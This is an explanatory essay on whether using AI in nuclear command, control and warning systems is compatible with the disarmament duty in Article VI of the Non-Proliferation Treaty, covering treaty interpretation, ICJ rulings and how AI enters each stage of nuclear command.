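# AI in Nuclear Weapons Systems and the Duty to Disarm under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

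## The treaty, the duty to disarm, and AI in nuclear forces

Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. More than half a century later, the nuclear-armed states are renewing their arsenals and are considering or have begun using artificial intelligence in the systems that warn of an attack, help leaders weigh a response and carry orders to the forces. The question is whether a state can do this and still meet its obligation under Article VI.

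### The bargain

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: China, France, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The two groups gave up very different things, according to the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* kept by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept inspection of their civil nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons but promise in Article I not to hand them to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state build its own. In return, the non-nuclear-weapon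 states get access to civil nuclear technology under Article IV, some assurance that their neighbours have given up the same option, and the promise in Article VI.

The treaty is much more exact about inspections than about disarmament. Article III gave the original non-nuclear parties 180 days to start negotiating their inspection agreements and a further eighteen months to bring them into force. Article VI provides for no inspectors and sets no numbers, and its only deadline is "an early date". The treaty was temporary at first, which gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, describes that decision as making the treaty permanent but entrenching an unequal bargain. The non-nuclear-weapon states still have the Review Conference, a meeting normally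 held every five years at which the parties examine how they are carrying out the treaty. It decides by consensus, so any party can block an outcome, and the most recent took place in 2026.

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, and together with the five they make up the nuclear-armed states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Because of the 1967 date, they are also unlikely to accept the terms on which they could join. India, for example, exploded its first device in 1974, so it would have to disarm before joining.

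North Korea's case is less clear because it joined the treaty and then announced its withdrawal in 2003 under Article X, which lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties because the legality of its withdrawal is still disputed. If the withdrawal was valid, Article VI no longer binds North Korea as a party. If it was not, North Korea is a non-nuclear-weapon state in open breach of Article II, which is a more serious problem than its failure to negotiate. Whether general international law imposes a similar duty to negotiate on all four states is a separate question.

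### The words of Article VI

Article VI is a single sentence. Each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures", and the sentence then gives those negotiations three objects:

- "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date";
- "nuclear disarmament";
- "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control", which would cover conventional forces too.

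Article VI indicates timing only for ending the nuclear arms race. The duty falls on all parties, so Ireland owes it as much as the United States does, though only a state with a nuclear arsenal has warheads to offer in negotiations.

Good faith is a legal standard of honest and reasonable conduct. A government that enters talks intending to wreck them does not meet it. "Effective measures" are the steps on which the parties must negotiate. The treaty does not list them, so one could argue that they include something new, such as a limit on software. The meaning of "arms race" is also open. States can compete in numbers, or they can run a qualitative arms race, improving their weapons and supporting systems without adding to them. Someone who reads Article VI as covering only numbers would have little objection to putting a better missile in an old silo.

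Lawyers writing about Article VI also almost always distinguish an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to make a genuine effort, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to bring about a stated outcome. A doctor owes a patient careful treatment but not a cure, whereas a builder hired to put on a roof owes a finished roof, and effort alone is not enough. If Article VI imposes an obligation of conduct, a state that negotiates honestly and gets nowhere has complied. If it is closer to an obligation of result, fifty years without disarmament begin to count as evidence of breach. The International Court of Justice addressed the question in a 1996 advisory opinion, but argument over it continues. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal chapter that applies the rules of treaty interpretation to the text, starts from the premise that the exact scope of the duty is uncertain.

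### From a warning to a launch order

AI enters nuclear weapons systems mostly through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as whatever allows the president to make informed and executable nuclear decisions. The American version has about 250 separate systems by some estimates, and it is the one outsiders know best. Other countries' versions differ a good deal. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), China has a much simpler system with less Cold War hardware to work around, and India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers. The description that follows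 therefore covers the American system.

When a missile leaves its silo on another continent, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the north of England then track it in mid-course. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes, so every later step must fit into the time left. Software already searches the sensor data for signs of a launch and automatically generates an alert when a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold.

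In the next stage, assessment, a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3, it relies on "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one faulty instrument cannot create the appearance of an attack by itself. Software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. A person, the commander of the joint US-Canadian warning command NORAD, judges whether North America is under attack.

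That judgment can rest on bad data. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a partly declassified US instruction from 2011, which later rules may have replaced. Its drafters accepted that operators can trade missed launches against false reports but can never eliminate false reports. Commanders tolerate more errors to get faster warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, but want near certainty about an attack on the United States. The same satellites serve both purposes, which is one reason to doubt that the two standards can be kept fully separate in a crisis.

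If the warning is not dismissed, it goes to the leader. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the US president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. They can advise, but only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this arrangement to a 1948 policy paper and to tradition more than to any statute. Decision-support software in the command centres presents options and their likely consequences. A launch-on-warning posture matters most at this stage because it allows retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land, which leaves the leader only minutes to decide on war from sensor data.

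Once the president has decided, pre-programmed systems can compose the order as an authenticated emergency action message. Command posts on the ground or in the air then send it to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers, who carry it out.

So software is used at every stage, though according to Saltini and colleagues none of these American systems makes the launch decision. Most of the older automation is rule-based. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini 2025) distinguishes this kind of AI, which has been part of NC3 since the Cold War, from machine learning. A rule-based program follows instructions written by engineers and handles situations they did not foresee badly. A machine-learning system extracts patterns from training data, and in deep learning, its most powerful form, even the designers have trouble explaining how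 the system reached a given output. Today's dispute is mainly about machine learning and how far it should be used in NC3.

### Modernisation and AI integration

Modernisation means replacing or upgrading warheads, delivery systems or NC3, whether or not the numbers change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $946 billion over ten years to operate and modernise US nuclear forces. The same office put the cost of sustaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. The programmes Cortino and Murphy list include Sentinel missiles to replace the Minuteman III and twelve Columbia-class submarines to replace fourteen Ohio-class ones. A new hull or rocket motor does not need machine learning. The submarine fleet will become smaller as it is modernised, which shows why counting is a poor test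 of an arms race.

AI integration is the use of machine-learning or other AI systems in nuclear weapons, in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or in systems that feed information to either. For example, in the last category, an intelligence agency might train a model to search satellite photographs for mobile missiles leaving their garages. The model's output could reach a president in a crisis even though no warhead, missile or command post has changed. Saltini points out that AI outside the NC3 architecture, in intelligence or conventional forces, can still affect nuclear decisions when it fails or when an adversary feeds it false data.

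Nuclear modernisation and the adoption of AI overlap where engineers build machine learning into a replacement for an old warning or communications system. Critics and defenders of modernisation often treat the two as one issue, which confuses the legal argument. An objection to a new missile applies whether or not its makers used AI, and an objection to opaque software in a warning centre applies however old the warheads are. National programmes differ in how much of each they include, and much of the detail is secret.

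### What "human in the loop" means

Governments usually answer worries about AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) takes its definition of the term from a 2012 US Defense Department policy on weapons in general. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself, but a supervisor can step in to stop it. A fully automated system has no person in either role. For a launch order, the first system would need the president's authorisation, the second would send the order unless somebody cancelled it, and the third would send it without anyone being able to stop it.

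All five nuclear-weapon states, as well as India and Pakistan, have made some statement in favour of human control over nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for such control, and Cortino and Murphy find no legal framework that binds nuclear-armed states to it.

Even under a firm rule that a human must authorise every launch, a president may still act on a threat assessment that software produced and that no one in the room has time to check. People tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. The worry applies equally to the duty officer who decides whether to pass an alert up the chain at all.

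### Three answers

Article VI dates from 1968 and does not mention AI, and no court has ruled on AI in nuclear forces. Anyone applying the article to a machine-learning system in a warning centre has to argue from its general words about negotiation, arms races and disarmament. People who do so have reached three positions.

One view is that modernising nuclear forces with AI breaches Article VI, because states that keep improving these forces while failing to negotiate are continuing the arms race they promised to end. A second view is that such modernisation is compatible with Article VI, because the article requires states to negotiate in good faith but does not forbid them to maintain or improve their weapons in the meantime. A third view is that limits on AI in nuclear command, above all a binding requirement for human control, are themselves a step towards disarmament and a proper subject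 for the negotiations that Article VI requires.

That last view depends on how one classifies risk reduction, which covers measures that make nuclear use less likely without necessarily cutting arsenals. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches as examples, and treats such measures as less formal than arms control. They have drawn more attention since New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. But a hotline removes no warheads, and a sceptic can fairly ask why a promise about software should count for more. It would also be hard to verify that parties were keeping such a promise. Verification has so far dealt mostly with things that inspectors can count or measure, such as missiles and nuclear material, and they can't count or measure code in a command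 post in the same way.

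## What Article VI requires

All three positions depend on a reading of Article VI, and lawyers have settled rules for reading treaties. Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context, which includes the preamble, and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of any later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means. Drafting history comes last, mostly to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is still unclear. The NPT is a year older than the Vienna Convention, but *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament* (Hayashi, 2020) explains that the same rules exist in customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

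### The words and the preamble

The parties undertake "to pursue negotiations". Roscini (2015), in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, reads this as a duty to negotiate in good faith, not a promise that the talks will succeed. No state could promise that alone, since a disarmament treaty needs other signatories. He contrasts Article III, which obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude their inspection agreements as well as negotiate them. The drafters could evidently have written a similar requirement into Article VI if they had wanted one.

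Both sides of the argument quote the preamble, in which the parties declare their intention "to achieve at the earliest possible date" an end to the nuclear arms race and to take effective measures "in the direction of nuclear disarmament". Roscini finds this language aspirational. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific state that sued the United Kingdom over Article VI in 2014, emphasized the word "achieve" in its Memorial, the main written pleading in that case. It also pointed to a later passage that refers to eliminating nuclear weapons from national arsenals. The preamble makes the goal fairly clear, but sharing that goal does not necessarily commit a state to reaching it.

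An interpreter who gives more weight to the treaty's purpose can read Article VI more broadly. Rietiker, in *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, argues that purpose matters especially in a treaty that divides its parties into two unequal classes. He relies on *effet utile*, the principle that an interpreter should prefer a reading that gives a clause practical effect. He would also read the article in light of political, social and technological change since 1968, so it could cover technologies the drafters did not foresee. But a duty to negotiate seriously already has some practical effect, so *effet utile* does not by itself turn it into a duty to succeed.

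Lawyers also disagree about how the three objects of negotiation are related. If nuclear disarmament has to wait for general and complete disarmament, it may never happen. At the 2026 Review Conference, Russia said that efforts towards a nuclear-weapon-free world must be integrated into the framework of general disarmament. Burroughs (2026), in *Remarks of John Burroughs*, replies that the law contains no such condition and that states have already banned biological and chemical weapons by separate treaties. Roscini also finds no order among the three objects, except that ending the arms race looks the most urgent because of the words "at an early date". He reports that Nystuen and Graff Hugo doubt whether the clause on general disarmament creates a real obligation, while Joyner reads it as covering only nuclear weapons.

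Scholars also disagree about the phrase "effective measures". Joyner has argued that because Article VI speaks of disarmament, partial arms control that does not aim at eliminating arsenals fails to satisfy it. Others accept partial measures. Roscini takes a middle view, that arms control counts if it is the first step of an honest process towards disarmament, but not if states use it to put disarmament off. On his view, a limit on AI in nuclear command might or might not qualify, depending on what its sponsors meant to do next.

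### What the negotiators proposed and dropped

The Soviet Union and the United States wrote the first drafts of the NPT in 1965 for the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The drafts banned the spread of nuclear weapons but mentioned disarmament only in their preambles. The account that follows comes from the Memorial of the Marshall Islands, which is a legal pleading and therefore selective in that country's favor, though it quotes the committee's records at length.

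The committee's eight non-aligned members objected at once, asking in September 1965 that the ban be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and to limit, reduce and eliminate nuclear stocks. That November the UN General Assembly resolved, with no votes against, that the treaty should embody an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The next joint superpower text, in August 1967, added a right to peaceful nuclear energy but still confined disarmament to the preamble. Brazil called this text "one-sided and discriminatory".

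Two counter-proposals followed that autumn. Mexico's would have bound each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", on a list of specific agreements:

- a ban on all nuclear weapon tests;
- an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons;
- the liquidation of existing stockpiles;
- the elimination of nuclear weapons and their means of delivery from national arsenals.

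Mexico's text also covered a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Brazil proposed a duty to negotiate a treaty to end the arms race and eventually reduce and eliminate nuclear arsenals.

In January 1968 the superpowers agreed to include in Article VI of their new draft the duty to negotiate in good faith that Mexico had proposed, but they left out Mexico's list of specific measures. Sweden then secured a few additions, including the words "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". A reference to a complete test ban was added to the preamble.

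The drafting history offers considerable support for a narrow duty. States proposed a list of binding topics and the superpowers refused it, so it is hard to argue that the article implicitly includes that list. Roscini goes further and concludes that Article VI entered the treaty precisely because it did not commit anyone to conclude a disarmament agreement. The Marshall Islands responded by citing what governments said at the time. Fred Mulley, the British minister in Geneva, told the committee in January 1968 that his government wanted negotiations to begin as soon as possible and "produce speedy and successful results". In August, six weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the committee adopted an agenda under a heading taken from Article VI. The agenda suggested topics much like Mexico's, including the reduction and later elimination of stockpiles.

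Both sides also cite Mohamed Shaker, who took part in the negotiations as a delegate of the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) and later wrote their standard history. The Marshall Islands quoted his remark that many non-nuclear states saw negotiating as a means to concrete results. Roscini quotes his remark that a number of states accepted the duty to negotiate only "lukewarmly", because the superpowers would accept nothing else. The two remarks are compatible, because the non-nuclear states wanted results but settled for a promise to negotiate.

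None of these proposals mentioned warning or command systems. According to the Marshall Islands, the negotiators considered the quality of weapons as well as their number, and saw a test ban as the main way to limit improvements to warheads. But a test ban does little to stop a state from making its missiles more accurate, and nothing to stop it from improving its software.

### The 1996 advisory opinion

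In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The Court split seven to seven on the central part of its answer, and the president's casting vote broke the tie (International Court of Justice, 1996). The Court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. But all fourteen judges agreed on Article VI, which the Assembly had not asked about. They found that states must pursue negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament under international control, and must also "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations.

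In its reasoning, the Court went beyond the text of Article VI. It held that the duty exceeds "a mere obligation of conduct" and requires states "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament, by negotiating in good faith. It called this a twofold obligation to pursue negotiations and to conclude them.

Lawyers who resist the passage argue that an advisory opinion does not bind states. Christopher Ford, who was a US State Department official when he published on Article VI in 2007, suggests that the Court exceeded its powers by answering a question it had not been asked. The Court also gave little reasoning. It quoted Article VI and then stated what it meant, without working through the wording or the drafting history. Judge Schwebel, its vice-president, complained at the time that the Court had not tested the conclusion in argument. Roscini thinks the passage is hard to reconcile with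 the ordinary meaning of the text. William Boothby, a retired legal adviser to the Royal Air Force, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II* (2026) that a duty to negotiate and achieve a specified outcome may seem "somewhat problematic" to some.

Some of these objections have decent replies. The "precise result" passage appears only in the reasoning, but the words "bring to a conclusion" appear in the formal finding, which was unanimous. The Court also stated that the grounds it left out of its formal conclusions keep all their importance. Burroughs accepts that a duty to negotiate does not normally include a duty to agree, but argues that the judges deliberately made an exception for the NPT because the treaty names its objective so clearly. He adds that the need to prevent nuclear war probably influenced them, which a critic would call a policy reason.

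States have not accepted the finding unanimously either, although the General Assembly has endorsed it every year since 1996. In 2006 members voted separately on the paragraph that contains it. According to the Marshall Islands, 168 states voted in favour and three against, with five abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against, and France and the United Kingdom abstained, so four of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states did not support the paragraph.

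The opinion also matters for the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's president in 1996, found it "not unreasonable to think" that the twofold duty had become customary law, which would bind India, Israel and Pakistan as well. Burroughs thinks a close reading of the opinion almost compels this conclusion. Roscini disagrees. He points out that the Court attached the duty to the treaty's parties, "the vast majority of the international community", and not to all states. He also argues that a custom about nuclear disarmament can hardly form against the practice of the states that have the weapons. Roscini's view seems stronger, since the Court never expressly called the duty customary.

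### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered them for the United Nations. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept the Court's jurisdiction for these cases, and none did.

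The case against the United Kingdom was the only one of the three to rest on the NPT itself. The International Court of Justice's judgment, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), reproduces the claims. One was that the United Kingdom had violated Article VI "by taking actions to qualitatively improve its nuclear weapons system", by planning to keep it indefinitely, and by failing to pursue negotiations to end the arms race. A second made the same claim under customary law. A third was that the United Kingdom had failed to act in good faith by "modernizing, updating and upgrading" its arsenal while failing to negotiate.

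In its Memorial, the Marshall Islands conceded that the United Kingdom had stopped adding to its warheads, but objected to improvements in British nuclear forces. It listed a new arming and fusing system that would make the warheads more effective against hardened targets, a life-extended Trident missile with better guidance, and a quieter replacement submarine. It argued that "arms race" ordinarily covers improvement as well as numbers, citing a paragraph that called for agreements to stop the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons, from a 1978 General Assembly document adopted without a vote. The 1985 Review Conference had quoted that paragraph in full. Legal opinions written for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament make a similar case against later British plans.

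In all three of these claims, the Marshall Islands argued that the upgrades breached Article VI in combination with a failure to negotiate. Even a complete victory might therefore not have settled whether an upgrade alone can breach it.

The International Court of Justice never reached the merits of the Marshall Islands' case against the United Kingdom. It upheld the first of the United Kingdom's five preliminary objections, that no legal dispute existed between the two countries when the case began, and did not consider the others. Under the Court's test, the evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts, which the judges took as encouragement rather than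 an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. But the United Kingdom was not there, and the Marshall Islands did not specify what the United Kingdom in particular had done wrong. The Court also refused to treat the lawsuit itself as the start of the dispute, or to infer a dispute from the two countries' votes on General Assembly resolutions that each contained many propositions.

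Eight judges upheld the objection and eight rejected it, so the president's casting vote decided the matter. Judge Crawford wrote in dissent that neither the Court nor its predecessor had ever rejected a case outright on this ground, and that "objective awareness" was a new requirement. The Court dismissed the Indian and Pakistani cases on the same day.

The dismissal therefore leaves open whether modernisation breaches Article VI. A state could in principle cure the defect by sending a letter of complaint and suing again, but in 2017 the United Kingdom narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented. A binding ruling on the meaning of Article VI looks unlikely for the foreseeable future.

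### What good faith demands

Courts and arbitrators have often had to decide whether a state negotiated in good faith on matters other than disarmament, and they have rarely required agreement. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, stated the usual rule in 1931, in a case between Lithuania and Poland. States that have promised to negotiate must start talks and pursue them as far as possible, but they need not reach an agreement. Roscini collects most of the later tests of good faith.

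The *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969) concerned the division of the seabed between West Germany and its neighbours. The Court held that negotiations must be "meaningful", and that they are not when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". Applied to Article VI, this would require a nuclear-weapon state to treat at least some part of its nuclear posture as open to change. In 1972, in a dispute between Greece and West Germany over claims under the Treaty of Versailles, an arbitral tribunal similarly held that a party that promises to negotiate must try to compromise, even if that means giving up "strongly held positions earlier taken".

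*Lake Lanoux* (1957) was an arbitration over a French plan to divert water that flowed into Spain. The tribunal listed signs of bad faith, including breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delay, disregard of agreed procedures and "systematic refusals to take into consideration adverse proposals or interests". By this standard, a nuclear-weapon state would have to show that it had considered other states' proposals, even if it rejected them. A policy of voting against every proposal without offering an alternative would be difficult to defend.

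The tribunal in that case held that France could go ahead with its works without first getting Spain's agreement. This gives some support to a state that modernises while it negotiates. But in *Pulp Mills* (2010) the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to negotiate with Argentina by authorising two mills on a shared river before the period for talks had ended. Each decision depended on a particular treaty with its own consultation procedure. Article VI has neither a consultation procedure nor a fixed period for talks, so neither case applies to it directly.

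The *Interim Accord* case (2011) arose from a dispute between Greece and its northern neighbour over the name Macedonia. The Court held that good faith "cannot be measured by the result obtained", and that it must look at whether the parties behaved in a way that made meaningful negotiations possible. This is in tension with the "precise result" language of 1996, although the Court was interpreting a different text. Decades without disarmament therefore do not prove that a nuclear-weapon state has acted in bad faith. A complainant would need evidence of how the state behaved. Roscini, citing Judge Owada, adds that courts presume good faith until someone rebuts it.

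*Bolivia v. Chile* (2018) concerned whether a duty to negotiate existed at all. Bolivia argued that Chile had bound itself, through decades of statements and diplomatic exchanges, to negotiate Bolivian access to the Pacific. The Court rejected this by twelve votes to three, holding that the terms, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations must show an intention to be legally bound. Article VI easily meets this test because the parties "undertake" to negotiate in a ratified treaty, though a softer promise made at a diplomatic conference might not.

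Most of these disputes had two or three parties, which had usually held some talks already. Article VI, however, binds nearly every country, and the treaty names no forum for negotiations. The Marshall Islands argued that a duty to pursue negotiations must therefore include an honest attempt to start them. That seems right, since otherwise a state could comply without ever negotiating. How the five nuclear-weapon states have behaved is a separate question of fact.

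### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The parties have agreed three times on what carrying out Article VI would involve. In 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely, they adopted a programme that included a complete test ban by 1996, a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons globally. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps. The sixth is an "unequivocal undertaking by the nuclear-weapon States" to eliminate their arsenals completely. Another calls for a smaller role for nuclear weapons in security policy and for agreed measures to reduce their operational status, which broadly means how ready they are for launch. In 2010 the parties reaffirmed these commitments in an action plan with 22 actions on disarmament. They also recognised the "legitimate interests" of non-nuclear-weapon states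 in constraining the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons. The 2010 agreement was still the last substantive outcome of any Review Conference when the 2026 meeting opened, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

If these texts count as later agreements about the meaning of Article VI, interpreters have to take them into account, and "effective measures" has a fairly definite meaning. Joyner takes this view and concludes that the nuclear-weapon states are in breach. The Marshall Islands made much the same argument.

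Hayashi draws two conditions from conclusions that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2018, and the claim fails both. The first is that all the parties must agree on what the treaty means, but only 175 of 179 attended in 1995, 158 of 187 in 2000 and 172 of 190 in 2010. Joyner argues that the absent states acquiesced. The second condition is harder to satisfy, because the parties must agree in substance, and consensus only means that nobody in the room objected. Many non-nuclear-weapon states treat the thirteen steps as necessary for compliance, while the nuclear-weapon states treat them as options. By 2003 the United States was openly saying that it no longer supported all thirteen.

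Hayashi's argument is persuasive on the narrow point, but the promises still matter. She allows that they can serve as a supplementary aid to interpretation, which a court may consult but need not follow. They also bear on good faith in the ordinary sense, because a government that gives an unequivocal undertaking and drops it three years later makes it easier to doubt the rest of what it says in negotiations.

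### Narrow and broad readings

Writers often divide readings of Article VI into narrow ones, which require states to pursue talks, and broad ones, which require them to reach disarmament and do nothing to frustrate it. Ford's reading is among the narrowest. According to Hayashi, Ford holds that Article VI requires states only to negotiate and sets no deadline. Roscini agrees that states have no duty to succeed but requires much more effort from them, adopting Joyner's phrase that they must "proactively, diligently, sincerely, and consistently" pursue negotiations. Burroughs reads the article broadly, as imposing a duty of result that binds every state. Rietiker's emphasis on purpose also favours a broad reading, and *The Meaning of Article VI* rejects the claim that state practice since 1968 has made the article meaningless.

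This sorting obscures some separate disagreements. A lawyer who denies that Article VI requires a result can still find a state in breach for making no serious effort. Joyner finds a breach mostly by relying on the Review Conference documents and a strict view of which measures count. The nuclear-weapon states' position also differs slightly from Ford's. Hayashi finds that they usually accept some duty to make progress on disarmament and point to the warheads they have retired, while insisting that they alone decide the pace. They could still claim that discretion even if everyone agreed that the duty was one of result.

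Article VI does not mention a duty not to frustrate disarmament, so that duty needs separate support. Its defenders rely on the general rule that states must perform treaties in good faith. The Marshall Islands argued that planning and budgeting to keep nuclear weapons for many decades undermines the disarmament that the United Kingdom had promised to negotiate. The limits of such a duty are hard to define, because the NPT allows the five nuclear-weapon states to have nuclear weapons while they negotiate, and old weapons need upkeep. If replacing a worn-out part is acceptable and building a more accurate missile is not, many projects will fall in between.

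### One upgrade under each reading

Suppose a nuclear-weapon state installs a machine-learning tool in its warning centre. The tool combines infrared satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports into one estimate of the probability that an attack is under way. It is faster than the old software and, in trials, raises fewer false alarms. An officer still decides whether to pass a warning on. The state adds no warheads or missiles and expects to use the tool for thirty years.

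On Ford's reading, a state's compliance with Article VI depends on whether it is negotiating. Whether its warning centre uses AI or its old software is more or less irrelevant.

Someone who follows Roscini would also start with the negotiations, but the tool could come up as evidence. If another government had proposed limits on AI in warning systems, for example, they would ask whether the state considered the proposal and gave reasons or refused to discuss the subject at all. Under *North Sea* and *Lake Lanoux*, a flat refusal would count against the state, though a single refusal would hardly amount to systematic refusal.

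Under Joyner's approach, the lawyer would consider the promises of 2000 and 2010 and ask whether the tool lowers the operational status of nuclear forces and reduces their role. The answer depends on how the state uses it. The state moves away from its promises if the faster estimate makes a launch-on-warning posture more workable, but closer to keeping them if the government concludes from the drop in false alarms that it can safely take its missiles off high alert.

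A lawyer arguing as the Marshall Islands did would ask whether the tool is a qualitative improvement of the state's "nuclear weapons system", and whether the state is pursuing any negotiation to halt such improvements. The Memorial's examples were mostly warheads, missiles and submarines. Warning software is further removed from the weapon than these, so the lawyer would first have to show that it is part of the system. Evidence that rivals were building similar tools in response would help, because an arms race involves more than one state.

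If Article VI requires a result, as Burroughs argues, the lawyer would ask whether the tool helps or hinders the elimination of nuclear weapons. The thirty-year service life seems to count against the tool, because it suggests that the government expects to keep nuclear forces that need its warnings for all of that time. But a state might reply that, even after giving up its own missiles, it would want good warning of an attack for as long as anyone else had them.

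Rietiker's emphasis on purpose complicates the matter further, because the parties also speak in the treaty's preamble of the need "to make every effort to avert the danger" of nuclear war. A lawyer who starts from that purpose would have to ask whether the tool makes nuclear war less likely. The trials would not settle this, because they cannot show how the tool would perform in a real attack or how far a tired officer would trust it.

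## How AI is entering nuclear forces

Governments keep most details of AI in their nuclear forces secret. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024) found that all nine nuclear-armed states are interested in advanced AI for their armed forces, but that information about its nuclear uses is severely limited. Outsiders rely mostly on officers' speeches, budget documents, contractors' publicity and guesses based on conventional programmes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, reports that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support in the nuclear field.

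### What AI does at each stage

Early-warning software receives infrared images from satellites and tracks from ground radars. It has to distinguish the heat of a rocket engine from fires, sunlit clouds and other clutter, and it produces an alert with an estimate of the missile's path. A duty crew checks the alert before passing it on. Machine learning may cope better than preset thresholds with dim or manoeuvring missiles, but a model can still miss a missile or raise a false alarm. Designers can train it on data from many test launches, but they have to rely on simulated data for a large nuclear attack because none has ever happened.

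Surveillance starts before any launch. An AI model searches satellite images for silos, aircraft and mobile launchers, or sonar recordings for submarines, and marks likely finds for an analyst. Decoys and camouflage can fool the model, and an analyst who sees only what it marked cannot easily notice what it missed.

Fusion software combines satellite images, intercepted messages, radar tracks and written reports into one account of what an adversary is doing. Intelligence officers use that account to brief commanders and, in a crisis, the country's leader. If three reports derive from one mistaken intercept and the software treats them as independent, it will overstate how likely they are to be right. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command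 and Control* that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

War planners start with a list of possible targets and an inventory of weapons. AI could propose which weapon to use against which target, and when. Officers would have plenty of time to vet these proposals in peacetime, but perhaps only minutes in a war. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes "adaptive targeting", in which algorithms would offer leaders a set of possible responses after an attack. If the target list still showed a command post at a site it had left a year earlier, the error could enter the plan unnoticed.

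At the decision-support stage, the system uses the attack assessment, the state of the country's own forces and the prepared plans to give the leader a short list of options with their likely consequences. Errors at this stage may be hard to see. The list could describe every option accurately but omit the option of waiting, or rank it last because the designers had assumed that delay would be very harmful. An adviser who doubted the ranking might struggle to find out how the system produced it, because deep learning is opaque, as Saltini describes.

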